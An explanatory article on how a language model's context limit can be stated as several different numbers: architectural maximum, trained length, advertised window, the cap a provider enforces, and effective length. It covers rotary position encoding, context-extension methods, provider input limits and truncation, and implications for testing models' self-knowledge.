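# Advertised and Effective Context Length: What Counts as a Language Model's True Context Limit

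## What a context window is, and why self-knowledge tests need its true size

A language model's context window is the text it can draw on while producing a reply, together with the reply itself. The window has a limited size, which developers measure in tokens. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. What the model learned in training takes up no room in the window, but any other text can influence the reply only if it is in the window. The window's size therefore limits how long a contract, codebase or conversation the model can handle in one piece.

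Suppose someone asks a model how large its context window is, and the model answers "one million tokens". The provider's documentation gives the same figure, and its service accepts a request of that length. The person then gives the model a reasoning task with longer and longer inputs, and it starts making mistakes far short of a million tokens. Was the model's answer about its context window correct?

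Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 among the models with a window of one million tokens. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with two OpenAI models and one from Google, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. All five were close to perfect at finding a fact in the text. On three simple tasks that required keeping track of a changing state, they often did no better than a crude guess, and sometimes worse. One of these tasks is the cup game. Balls lie under cups on a hundred tables, the text describes a series of swaps, and the model must give the final positions of the three balls on one table. The crude guess for this task is a random position for each ball.

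This result calls for some caution because the researchers told the models not to solve the tasks with code and ran only 50 samples of each dataset on these five models. A test at 512,000 tokens also can't show the length at which performance starts to decline. However, the researchers ran a selection of models at several lengths between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and state tracking declined steadily as the input grew, while recall of facts changed much less.

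Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the answer "one million" is correct. One can cite the documentation and the accepted request as evidence that it is, while the other can cite the cups as evidence that it isn't.

### What takes up the window

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, of English text, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. This estimate is loose because a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word splits into tokens, and other languages have different ratios. Models also differ in their tokenizers, the software that splits the text. Yen and colleagues measured their inputs with the tokenizer of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and inputs of 512,000 tokens often came to more than 600,000 with the commercial models' tokenizers. Each model's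 limit is counted in its own tokens, so two models with the same limit may have room for different amounts of text.

The user's words are only part of what the window holds. By Anthropic's account, everything in a request counts:

- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation
- every message so far, including images, documents and the results that tools have returned
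- the definitions of the tools that the model may use
- the reply, including any reasoning that the model writes before its visible answer

OpenAI likewise defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including input, output and reasoning tokens. The reasoning tokens are easy to overlook because users may never see them, but a two-line answer can require thousands.

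Input and output therefore share the same window. In an example from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, a model supports 8,192 tokens and an application reserves 1,500 of them for the answer, which leaves at most 6,692 for the input. An input of 7,500 tokens would fit in the window but leave too little space for a 1,500-token answer. In a conversation, the available space shrinks further because each message and reply stays in the window and counts again at the next turn. On Anthropic's newer models, reasoning from earlier turns also stays by default, while the service removes it on most of the older ones. The same conversation can therefore fill the windows of two models at different speeds, even if the windows are the same size.

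So the longest document a person can usefully paste in is always shorter than the window. *LLMs in Qualitative Research (2026)*, a guide for researchers who analyze texts with language models, warns that the usable capacity is smaller than the advertised window for this reason. It adds that people using a chat interface may not notice when they have exceeded the limit, because the software can drop or ignore the earlier part of the input.

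The number of tokens in use at a given moment, the fill, is separate from capacity, the subject here. The fill changes with every message and edit while capacity stays fixed, and a model could know one and be quite wrong about the other. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let models edit their own context as if it were a file. In one run, a model kept its fill at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens while it made 163 edits to a running list of the helper agents it was directing.

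### Self-facts and their answer keys

A self-fact is a fact about a model that the model itself can be asked about, such as the size of its context window, the name of its developer, or the date its training data end. To test whether a model knows such facts, a grader compares its responses with an answer key. If an entry in the key is wrong, the grader rejects the correct answer and accepts an incorrect one, and the scores don't reveal the error.

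The answer key for the developer's name is easy to write, but models still sometimes get the question wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus (2024)* collects examples of this. Asked in Chinese, Google's Bard said that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. *STEMMA (2026)* tested models with prompts meant to unsettle their account of who they are. Those that claimed another company as their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. All of these answers are easy to grade because a model's developer stays the same whatever the language of the question, the service that passes it on or the task the model is working on.

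The end date of the training data is somewhat harder to establish. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know (2026)* examined four models and found published dates for all but DeepSeek-V3.2, so an answer key based on developers' statements would have no entry for that model. The study can work without a published date because it judges a model's claims against its performance, comparing how often the model claims to know a dated fact with how often it answers questions about such facts correctly.

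A model's context length can be given as several different numbers, partly because the word "context" has more than one meaning. *You don't need long context (2026)* calls the term overloaded and defines window size as the most tokens that an endpoint can process in one call. An endpoint is the address at which a service makes a model available, so the definition covers both the model's own limits and any tighter limits set by the service. This definition is sensible for engineers, but it has an odd consequence for tests of self-knowledge, since the same model can have different window sizes on two services even if the model itself is identical on both.

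Shao and colleagues, for example, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of mathematical problems with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, although Anthropic lists the model's limit as one million. If someone had asked the model during the experiment how much text it could take in, "one million tokens" would have been correct for the model as Anthropic offers it but about thirty times too high for the experiment. A model can learn of such a local limit only if someone tells it or if it reaches the limit. It seems harsh to count its failure to mention the limit as a lack of self-knowledge, but a user who relied on the answer would have been misled.

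### Five numbers for one limit

At least five different lengths can pass for the size of a model's context window.

| Number | What it is | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural maximum | The longest sequence that the model's design or configuration file provides for | Read the file, if the developer has released it |
| Trained length | The longest sequences that the model actually saw in training | Read the developer's technical report, if there is one |
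| Advertised length | The context window that a provider states | Read the documentation or the announcement |
| Enforced cap | The length beyond which a given service refuses, cuts off or truncates a request | Send longer and longer requests |
| Effective length | The longest input at which the model still meets a stated score on a stated task | Run the task at longer and longer inputs |

These numbers can differ. Raschka, who gives a similar list, points out that an engineer can make a model run on longer sequences by changing a configuration value or rescaling the position encoding, which represents the order of tokens. The model may still be poor at finding and combining information at lengths it never learned to handle, so the first number can increase without any change in the last.

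On the page listing its million-token models, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot". It also explains there that its service rejects an input longer than the window with an error. The page therefore gives developers the exact length at which the service stops accepting text, but no figure for the shorter length at which quality falls off.

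A model may not have a single effective context length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a short run of alphabetically sorted words in a list of about 128,000 tokens. It succeeded 97 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of the time when the list also contained eight scattered runs that were almost sorted. Many of the study's failures came from models that used up their allowance of 16,000 output tokens, so a larger allowance might narrow the gap. Under these test conditions, though, a tester who required 90 percent success would put the effective length at 128,000 tokens or more for the first version of the task and below 128,000 for the second.

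### Comparing words with actions

A tester can find out what a model knows about itself by asking it or by watching what it does. A paired test does both for the same fact about the model, then compares the verbal and behavioral results.

Wordiness is a simple example because anyone can count words, so the behavior needs little interpretation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* compared models' descriptions of how verbose they are with the number of words they then produced. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the margin of error included zero.

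Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, built a much larger test on the same idea. They measured how twelve models behave in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measures, for each exam subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 percent for every subject, so its predictions did not distinguish the subjects where it gives in often from those where it seldom does. Over all models and evaluations, predictions made from a plain description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with behavior. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, and it was 0.28 when they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than about themselves.

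That comparison also applies to context length. A million tokens is now a common limit, and Anthropic alone lists more than a dozen models with it. A model that answers "one million" may only be repeating what is typical of similar models, yet its answer will often match the documentation. Testing for self-knowledge would therefore require models with unusual limits, or a control question about models in general.

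In a paired test of context length, the verbal half could ask the model how many tokens it can take in, and the behavioral half could give it a job with 600,000 tokens of material to see whether it reads everything at once or splits the work into parts. The tester needs a correct answer to score both halves against. Suppose the tester uses one million tokens, but the model becomes unreliable at 200,000 on this kind of job. A model that splits the material then loses marks for needless caution, while one that reads it all at once and gets the job wrong is scored as behaving correctly. If the tester uses 200,000 instead, the behavior is scored fairly, but a model that accurately reports its documented window appears not to know its own limit.

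A single wrong entry can also create a false conflict between a model's answer and its behavior. Suppose a model answers "one million" and then splits the job at 200,000. If both are scored against one number, they appear to contradict each other, which is what a paired test is meant to detect. But the answer may correctly give the advertised length while the split correctly reflects the effective length.

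A low score on a self-knowledge test could mean that the model knows nothing about itself, or that its behavior was too noisy or too uniform to predict. To guard against the second possibility, Blandfort and Pawar estimate a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, which is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in the measured behavior. They leave out cases where the behavior is too noisy or too uniform. The same precaution would help with effective length, which a tester has to estimate from a limited number of trials. It would not help a tester who has measured the wrong quantity, because more trials make the estimate more precise but don't show whether the question was about effective length.

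## The architectural maximum and the length used in training

Two of the five numbers are properties of the model and don't depend on the service that runs it. The architectural maximum depends mainly on how the model represents the order of its tokens, and the trained length depends on the texts its developers trained it on. In early language models the two were usually the same, which may be why people still treat them as one.

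### Why a model needs position information

Most language models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through attention. For each token, the model computes a query and a key, both lists of numbers. The query represents what would be relevant at that point, and the model matches it against the keys. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score, and the higher the score, the more the key's token influences what the model does next.

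The multiplication does not depend on where the tokens are. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so in the model's first layer, a question after either sentence would produce the same scores against the same keys. Developers therefore have to build position information into the model.

One way to represent a token's position is with a table. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a table of 1,024 rows, one for each position, and the model learned the numbers in each row during training. It adds the row for position 5 to whatever token comes fifth. A token at position 1,025 has no row, so the calculation can't go ahead. The architectural maximum of a model like this is therefore the number of rows in its table. An engineer could add rows, but they would hold meaningless numbers until someone trained them.

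### Rotary encoding has no last position

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, replaced the table with a formula. Their method, rotary position encoding or RoPE, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. The model then rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, pair number j turns by m × θⱼ, where

θⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

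Here d is the number of dimensions in the query or key, b is a constant known as the base, and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. A pair (x, y) at position m becomes

(x cos mθⱼ − y sin mθⱼ, x sin mθⱼ + y cos mθⱼ)

When the model multiplies a query at position m by a key at position n, the two rotations affect the score only through the difference between them, so the score depends on the tokens' contents and the distance m − n. Tokens at positions 3,000 and 2,900 have the same positional relation as tokens at positions 300 and 200.

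The formula works for any position m, so it sets no maximum sequence length, unlike a position table with 1,024 rows. Su and colleagues list this flexibility among its advantages. But a model may not have learned to use the angles the formula gives for positions beyond its training length.

In a model with a base of 10,000 and 128 dimensions in each attention head (one of the units that compute attention in parallel), the dimensions of each head form 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle about every 6.3 tokens. The slowest, with j = 63, turns by 10,000^(−126/128), or about 0.0001155 radians per token, so it needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn. If the developers train the model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than about 27 degrees, and 18 of the 64 pairs don't complete a full turn. A token 10,000 positions back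 would put the slowest pair at about 66 degrees, an angle that never came up in training.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran Meta's first LLaMA models beyond their trained length of 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. The smallest model's perplexity was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's. Beyond its trained length, the model failed even when the text it needed was close by. For example, it couldn't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence was at position 2,900.

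Chen and colleagues explained this with a small simulation. They fitted the attention formula to random scores between roughly −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. Beyond that distance, the fitted curve could rise above 8,000. A few extreme scores for distant tokens are enough to outweigh the reasonable scores for near ones.

Rotary encoding may also have a limit that training can't remove. According to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), an attention head has to tell neighboring positions apart while keeping its preference for relevant content stable over long distances. The fast pairs help it tell positions apart but can make that preference less stable. As the context grows, fewer settings satisfy both requirements, and beyond a certain length none does. The proof covers one head in one layer under specific conditions, so it doesn't give a token limit for a whole model.

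### What the configuration file establishes

Open-weight models come with a configuration file that tells software how to build and run the model, and it often includes a maximum number of positions. For GPT-2, this number is the size of the position-embedding table, and raising it without adding rows would break the model. For a rotary model, it records the length the developer intends to support, and software can use it to decide how much input to allow. It doesn't establish that the developer trained the model at that length or that the model works well there.

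Engineers also have several ways to extend a model beyond the length given in the entry. Chen and colleagues' method, position interpolation, squeezes the positions together. To extend a model from length L to a longer length L′, it replaces each position m with m × L/L′. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens divides every position by four, so token 8,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 had before. All angles stay within the trained range, but neighboring tokens are a quarter of a step apart, and the model has to adapt to the finer spacing.

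That took little extra training. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens was below 20 before any extra training, and after 1,000 steps it was 6.95, slightly better than the original model's 7.2 at 2,048. When a model was trained on longer sequences without squeezing the positions, its usable window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps.

Position interpolation slows all the pairs equally, including the fast ones that help a model tell neighboring tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, reported that earlier models extended in this way began to deteriorate at about eight times their original length. Their own method treats each pair according to how many turns it completes within the original length. In the Llama models, they left pairs with more than 32 turns alone, slowed those with less than one turn by the full factor, and used a mixture for the rest.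 Applied to the example with 64 pairs and an original length of 4,096 tokens, the rule gives these results:

| Pair (j) | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | What YaRN does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | Leaves it unchanged |
| 20 | 112 | 37 | Leaves it unchanged |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | Slows it partly |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | Slows it by the full factor |
| 63 | 54,400 | 0.08 | Slows it by the full factor |

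The reasoning is that a pair with many turns has already passed through every angle, so longer inputs produce no new ones. A pair that never completed a turn would reach unfamiliar angles, and slowing its rotation prevents that. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

Developers still use this method. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with a context length of "262,144 natively and extensible up to 1,000,000 tokens". According to the model card, the page that documents the model, users can extend the context by editing a few lines of the configuration file. They set the type of position encoding to YaRN, the original maximum to 262,144 and the factor to 4. The weights, which hold what the model learned in training, stay the same.

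Multiplying the original maximum of 262,144 by the recommended factor of 4 gives 1,048,576 tokens, slightly more than the card's upper figure of 1,000,000. For an earlier model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Qwen recommends the same factor and original maximum but gives the upper figure as 1,010,000. A tester could therefore defend 262,144, 1,000,000 or 1,048,576 as the architectural maximum of Qwen3.8-27B, depending on whether the number comes from the original settings, the card or the multiplication. Setting the factor to 8 would configure the model for about two million tokens, but Qwen doesn't promise that it would be useful at that length.

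Qwen warns that the extension may also reduce performance on shorter texts, because the notable open-source frameworks all apply the same factor to every input, however short. It advises users to make the change only when they need it and to choose the smallest factor that suffices, such as 2 for inputs of about 524,000 tokens. In 2023, Peng and colleagues described an alternative in which the factor starts at 1 and grows only once the input exceeds the original length.

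The longer figure still reflects some usable capacity. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a test from the technical report on Qwen3-VL, a related model that can process video. The model had to find a single relevant frame in a long video. It succeeded every time at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, and 99.5 percent of the time at up to a million tokens with a YaRN extension. Finding one frame is easy for a long-context test, but a model that broke down beyond its native length, as LLaMA did in 2023, would have failed.

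### Trained length

The trained length depends on how the model was trained, so editing its configuration file can't change it. For example, Peng and colleagues configured one of their models for 128,000 tokens but trained it on sequences of at most 64,000. They found that it could still predict text out to 128,000 tokens.

Even where developers describe the training in full, the trained length needs interpretation because they usually train in stages. Attention takes a lot of computation on long sequences, so most of the training uses short ones. *Beyond Real* (2025) follows a common recipe with two small models, training them first on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000, and then on another 10 billion in sequences of 32,000, with the base raised from 10,000 to 500,000. A larger base slows the rotation, most of all in the pairs that already rotate slowly, so long distances produce smaller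 angles. The trained length of these models is 32,000 tokens, but five-sixths of their training used sequences of 4,000.

Sometimes the second stage needs no change to the position encoding. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes small models based on two current designs, OLMo3 and Qwen3.5, all trained first at 8,000 tokens and then at 64,000. The OLMo3-based models used YaRN with a factor of 8 for the longer stage. The Qwen3.5-based models, which already had a base of 10 million, were trained on the longer sequences with their encoding unchanged.

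The same experiments show that a training sequence of 64,000 tokens may not contain any long-distance relationships. Developers often fill a sequence with several documents. In *ArchSpace*, attention stops at the boundary between documents and the position count restarts from zero, so a sequence of sixteen 4,000-token documents gives the model no training on distances over 4,000 tokens. *ArchSpace* used a data mix for long-context training, so this extreme case is probably not typical of its models. But a developer could truthfully report "trained at 64K" for a model that had seldom been trained on distances close to 64,000 tokens.

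### Long distances are rare in training

Long distances between tokens are uncommon even when a single document fills the whole sequence. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs that are i positions apart. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair at the greatest distance, the first and last tokens.

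If every training sequence filled the window, about a quarter of all pairs of tokens would be at least half the window apart, and about a sixteenth would be at least three-quarters of the window apart. Real documents are often shorter than the window, so long distances are even rarer. In SlimPajama, a large public collection of training text, An and colleagues found that with a window of 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20 percent of the total, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent.

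To test whether this matters, they trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models, one on sequences of 2,000 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,000. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it until the model could no longer find at least two of them. The model trained on longer sequences could handle 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion to reach the same length.

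The difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared the models by how often each had encountered a given distance in training. Both could handle texts of 1,280 tokens once they had encountered that distance about 100 billion times. So exposure to a distance seems to have mattered more than the nominal length of the training sequences. But the experiment involved only two small models and one retrieval task, and the researchers could vary the frequency of distances only indirectly, by changing the amount of training and the sequence length, which affect other things as well.

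A second experiment tests the cause more directly. An and colleagues replaced the rare large distances in finished models with smaller ones that were common in training, without training the models further. In their example of a nine-token sequence, the distances from the last token to each token, including itself, are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The method first changes these to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. It then slightly raises the distances of the far tokens so that the model can distinguish them from the nearest ones.

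Scores on the hidden-number test rose by an average of 18 points across seven open-weight models. The models must already have been able to use distant text, since they did so once the method assigned it a familiar distance. This is good evidence that large distances were causing trouble, but weaker evidence that they did so because they were rare in training. Removing the large distances would also have removed any other fault specific to them.

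*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses the explanation mathematically as an upper limit on how much training can change the attention paid to a position. The limit is proportional to how often the position occurs, so the model can learn almost nothing from a position that almost never occurs. This seems right for what the model learns directly from examples at that position. However, a rotary model uses the same weights at every distance, so what it learns from short distances can carry over to long ones, though experiments are needed to determine how far.

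In 2024, An and colleagues found that most open-weight models were reliable over less than half of their trained length, but those models are now old. The commercial models that Yen and colleagues tested in 2026 retrieved facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens. Their developers may have trained them more on long distances between tokens or found a way to make less of that training sufficient, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing the training data.

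### Llama 4 Scout

Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025, is a hard case because its advertised context window is about forty times the length Meta gives for training. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertises a window of 10 million tokens but states that Scout "is both pre-trained and post-trained with a 256K context length". Meta's *Llama 4* product page also gives the 10 million figure.

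Scout may have been trained on sequences longer than 256,000 tokens. Between pre-training and post-training, Meta put the model through "mid-training", which included extending the context with specialized datasets. Meta credits this stage with making the 10-million-token window possible, but its announcement doesn't give the length of the sequences. However, Meta attributes Scout's long context window to "length generalization", the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training, which suggests that none of the training sequences were close to 10 million tokens.

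The design is meant to make such generalization easier. Most of Scout's layers use rotary encoding, but some layers in between have no position encoding. Those layers have no angles, so a distant token can't produce an unfamiliar one, and the model relies on the other layers for information about order. Meta also adjusts the attention scores when the model runs, for the same purpose as YaRN does. It calls the design iRoPE and names "infinite" context as the long-term goal.

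Meta supports the larger figure with tests in which the model retrieves a hidden fact from a long text, and with measurements of how well it predicts code over 10 million tokens. Both show that the model keeps functioning far beyond 256,000 tokens, whereas LLaMA could not function beyond 2,048. They are weaker evidence that the model can use everything it has read, because a retrieval test requires it to use only one passage, and a model can often predict the next token of a program from the few hundred tokens before it.

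Meta published two numbers for Scout in the same announcement, 10 million and 256,000 tokens, so a tester could defend either as the correct answer.

### Closed models

Outsiders usually know neither the architectural maximum nor the training length of a closed model, because the provider keeps the configuration file and weights private and seldom publishes the length of the training sequences. Knowing that a model uses rotary encoding would not be enough to predict its behavior, which also depends on the base, the number of rotated dimensions, the scaling and the training length, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026).

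The survey's example is Qwen3.8-Max, whose architecture is undisclosed. The survey recommends writing "unknown" rather than filling in the settings of earlier Qwen models. An answer key for questions about a closed model's training sequence length should also say "unknown", because a tester can ask the model for the length but has nothing to score the reply against.

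## The advertised figure and the cap a provider enforces

The provider of a closed model can keep its architecture and training private, but it has to tell customers how much text they can send. This makes the advertised length the easiest of the five numbers to look up. The enforced cap is the length at which requests start to fail, and it can be well below the advertised length.

### GPT-6 Astra's window and its input limit

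OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is the sum of a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. A customer who sends 950,000 tokens and wants a one-word answer therefore exceeds the input limit, even though the request and the answer together would fill only about 90 percent of the window. OpenAI reserves the other 128,000 tokens for output, however short the answer is.

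A web version of *GPT-6 Astra* gives the window and the maximum output but omits the input limit of 922,000 tokens, so some readers of the documentation will miss it. It also lists a rate limit of 500,000 tokens a minute for customers on the lowest paid tier. That is just over half the maximum input, so a new customer who tests the window may reach the rate limit before the input limit.

A pricing threshold can also look like a context limit. If an input is longer than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges double the standard input price and one and a half times the standard output price for the whole request. At the standard $10 per million tokens, an input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. AWS's page for the same model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the two sets of prices under "Short Context Window (272K)" and "Long Context Window (1.05M)", which a hurried reader could take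 to mean that the model comes in two sizes. Anthropic charges its standard price up to the full million tokens on all its million-token models except Claude Haiku 5.5, where prompts over 100,000 tokens cost more.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the same context window, input limit and output limit as before. The price still rises when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, but the standard input price has fallen to $8 per million tokens.

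If someone with a long document to send asks either model how much text it can take in, 922,000 tokens is a better answer than the advertised 1,050,000.

### A 400,000-token model that rejected 300,000 tokens

The difference between window and input limit has confused researchers. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether users' instructions survive compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to free up space. Software often compacts when the window is nearly full, so they wanted conversations that filled about 80 percent of it. For one of their models, GPT-5.4 mini, the target was 320,000 tokens, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* lists a window of 400,000.

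OpenAI's service consistently returned errors at that length. Samples of about 300,000 tokens also failed, with a message that the input exceeded the model's context window. At about 250,000 tokens some requests still failed, so the researchers settled on 220,000. They suggested that an undisclosed system prompt might be taking up the missing space.

The space reserved for output is a better explanation. OpenAI's page for the model gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens but no maximum input. Subtracting that maximum output from the window leaves 272,000 tokens for input. Microsoft lists this split for GPT-5.1, an earlier model with the same window. *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)*, a third-party copy of Microsoft's model table, gives it for GPT-5.4 mini.

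A limit of 272,000 tokens would reject every input of 300,000 or 320,000 tokens. It would also explain the mixed results at 250,000. Wang and colleagues built most of their samples by joining shorter conversations, and they allowed a sample to exceed its target by up to 25 percent. A sample with a target of 250,000 tokens could therefore contain up to 312,500. At a target of 220,000, the maximum was 275,000, so few if any samples would have exceeded the limit.

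A hidden system prompt would have needed about 100,000 tokens to push a 300,000-token input past the advertised window, which seems unlikely. OpenAI's *Get input token counts* gives an example for GPT-6 Astra in which the request "Tell me a joke." comes to 11 tokens in all. That leaves no room for a long hidden prompt if the count includes everything the model receives. The example doesn't settle the matter because it is for a different model, but sending GPT-5.4 mini one request of 271,000 tokens and another of 273,000 could.

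If the limit is 272,000 tokens, the 220,000 that the researchers reached by trial and error is 81 percent of it, which is close to their original aim. Their compaction results don't depend on the explanation.

It is easy to mistake the full context window for the input limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* advertises "a 400k context window" for the mini model, but Box's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini model card* lists an "input context window" of 400,000 tokens. pi.dev's *GPT-5.4 mini* provides settings for a harness, the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its context. The settings include the 400,000 and 128,000 figures but no separate input limit. A harness that used only the larger figure and waited to compact its context until the window was 80 percent full, at 320,000 tokens, would get an error before it compacted anything.

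### What happens when a Claude model runs out of space

Anthropic doesn't reserve a fixed part of the window for output, so the input can take up nearly all of it, and the reply gets whatever is left.

On every model, Anthropic's service rejects a request if the input alone exceeds the context window, with the message "prompt is too long". Developers also set a maximum length for each reply, called max_tokens. On Claude 4.5 and newer models, the service accepts a request even if the input and max_tokens add up to more than the window. If the reply then reaches the end of the window, the model stops and the service returns the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded".

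Suppose a developer sends Claude Opus 5.5 an input of 950,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 128,000. The total of 1,078,000 exceeds the one-million-token window, but the service accepts the request. The model then has 50,000 tokens for its reasoning and its answer. If that is enough, the developer notices nothing. If it isn't, the answer is cut off, and a tester who ignores the stop reason may mark it wrong when the model ran out of space.

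Models older than Claude 4.5 return an error before generating a reply if the input plus the maximum reply length exceeds the context window, unless the developer opts in to the newer behavior. With a window of 200,000 tokens, an input of 190,000 fails if the developer allows a reply of 20,000 tokens and succeeds if the developer allows 5,000. The input cap for the same model therefore depends on the reply length the developer allows.

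Requests that contain images or documents can also fail below the token limit. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images or PDF pages in one request to a model with a million-token context window, but it warns that large files may exceed the request size limit before they fill the window.

### One model with several caps

Cloud companies often sell access to other developers' models, sometimes with a different cap from the developer's own. In June 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.8 with a window of one million tokens on its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, but only 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry.

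Anthropic's current page lists one million tokens for the model and no longer mentions an exception for Foundry. Microsoft may have raised the cap, or Anthropic may have shortened the page. A tester who uses Foundry would need to check the cap there.

In another case, the cap for a single model clearly changed. When GPT-5.4 Pro arrived on Foundry in March 2026, its window there was 400,000 tokens "at the moment", with a larger one "coming soon", according to futurework.blog's *GPT-5.4 now available in Microsoft Foundry* (2026). The later copy of Microsoft's table lists 1,050,000 tokens, the same window that OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* gives for the model on OpenAI's own service.

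The model is very unlikely to have learned either figure from its training data, which ended in August 2025. A service can include a model's limit in the request, as Anthropic does for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but most models don't receive this information.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose the cap, and may set it far below the model's maximum to save memory. The developer's model card then does not show the cap in force.

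### Truncation without an error

An error at least shows the user that there is a limit. Some software shortens the input instead and carries on.

According to Anthropic, chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. The user may then never reach a limit that ends the conversation, but the model may no longer have an important instruction from the first message.

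OpenAI offers developers a similar option through a setting called truncation. According to OpenAI, an input that is too long produces an error by default. If the developer sets truncation to "auto", the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. OpenAI has deprecated the setting, meaning it advises against using it and may remove it. CloudBase's *Context Management* describes the same choice on another platform, also with an error as the default. If a developer turns truncation on for every request, the application's users never see the error.

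Truncation can also start well below the advertised window. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported sending a text of about 100,000 tokens to GPT-5.2, which has a 400,000-token window, with truncation set to "auto". The usage record showed an input of only 72,019 tokens. A second user reproduced the problem with OpenAI's token-counting tool, which counted the same text as 136,958 tokens with truncation off and 72,002 with it on.

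The second user then divided a text of about 136,400 tokens into separate messages:

| Messages | Tokens in the longest message | Tokens left after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136,406 | 72,002 |
| 2 | 77,951 | 130,465 |
| 2 | 68,208 | 136,414 (nothing lost) |
| 3 | 58,465 | 136,420 (nothing lost) |

These results suggest a limit of about 72,000 tokens on any single message. In the second row, 130,465 tokens remained, which is 72,000 more than the roughly 58,465 in the shorter message. The service seems to have cut the longer message to about 72,000 tokens and left the shorter one intact.

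According to OpenAI's reference, trimming can begin early on some models because the service subtracts the maximum output from the input limit before it counts tokens. For GPT-5.2, that would leave 272,000 minus 128,000, or 144,000 tokens, with the output reserve subtracted twice. But the texts in these tests were all shorter than 144,000 tokens, so the subtraction alone can't explain the cuts. Half of 144,000 is 72,000, so the service may also have limited each message to half of the total. The reference contains no such rule, and the match could be a coincidence.

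### Finding the cap in force

A tester should start with the model's page on the platform that will run the test. If the page gives a maximum input, that is the figure to check. If it gives only a context window and a maximum output, the input cap could be either the whole window or the window minus the maximum output. For GPT-5.4 mini, it would be either 400,000 or 272,000 tokens.

The tester next prepares inputs of known length. OpenAI's counting tool returns the exact number of tokens the model will receive, including those that mark where each message begins and who wrote it. A local tokenizer can miss those markers, and it doesn't handle images or files. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the company's count as an estimate that may be off by a small amount, so a tester can't rely on it to locate a cap to the exact token.

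The tester can then find the cap by bisection, which means testing the midpoint between a length that works and a length that fails, and repeating this with the half that still contains the cap. Suppose that GPT-5.4 mini accepts 200,000 tokens and rejects 400,000, and that the real cap is 272,000. The search would go like this:

| Request | Input tokens | Result | The cap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
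| 1 | 300,000 | Error | 200,000 and 300,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | Accepted | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| 3 | 275,000 | Error | 250,000 and 275,000 |
| 4 | 262,500 | Accepted | 262,500 and 275,000 |
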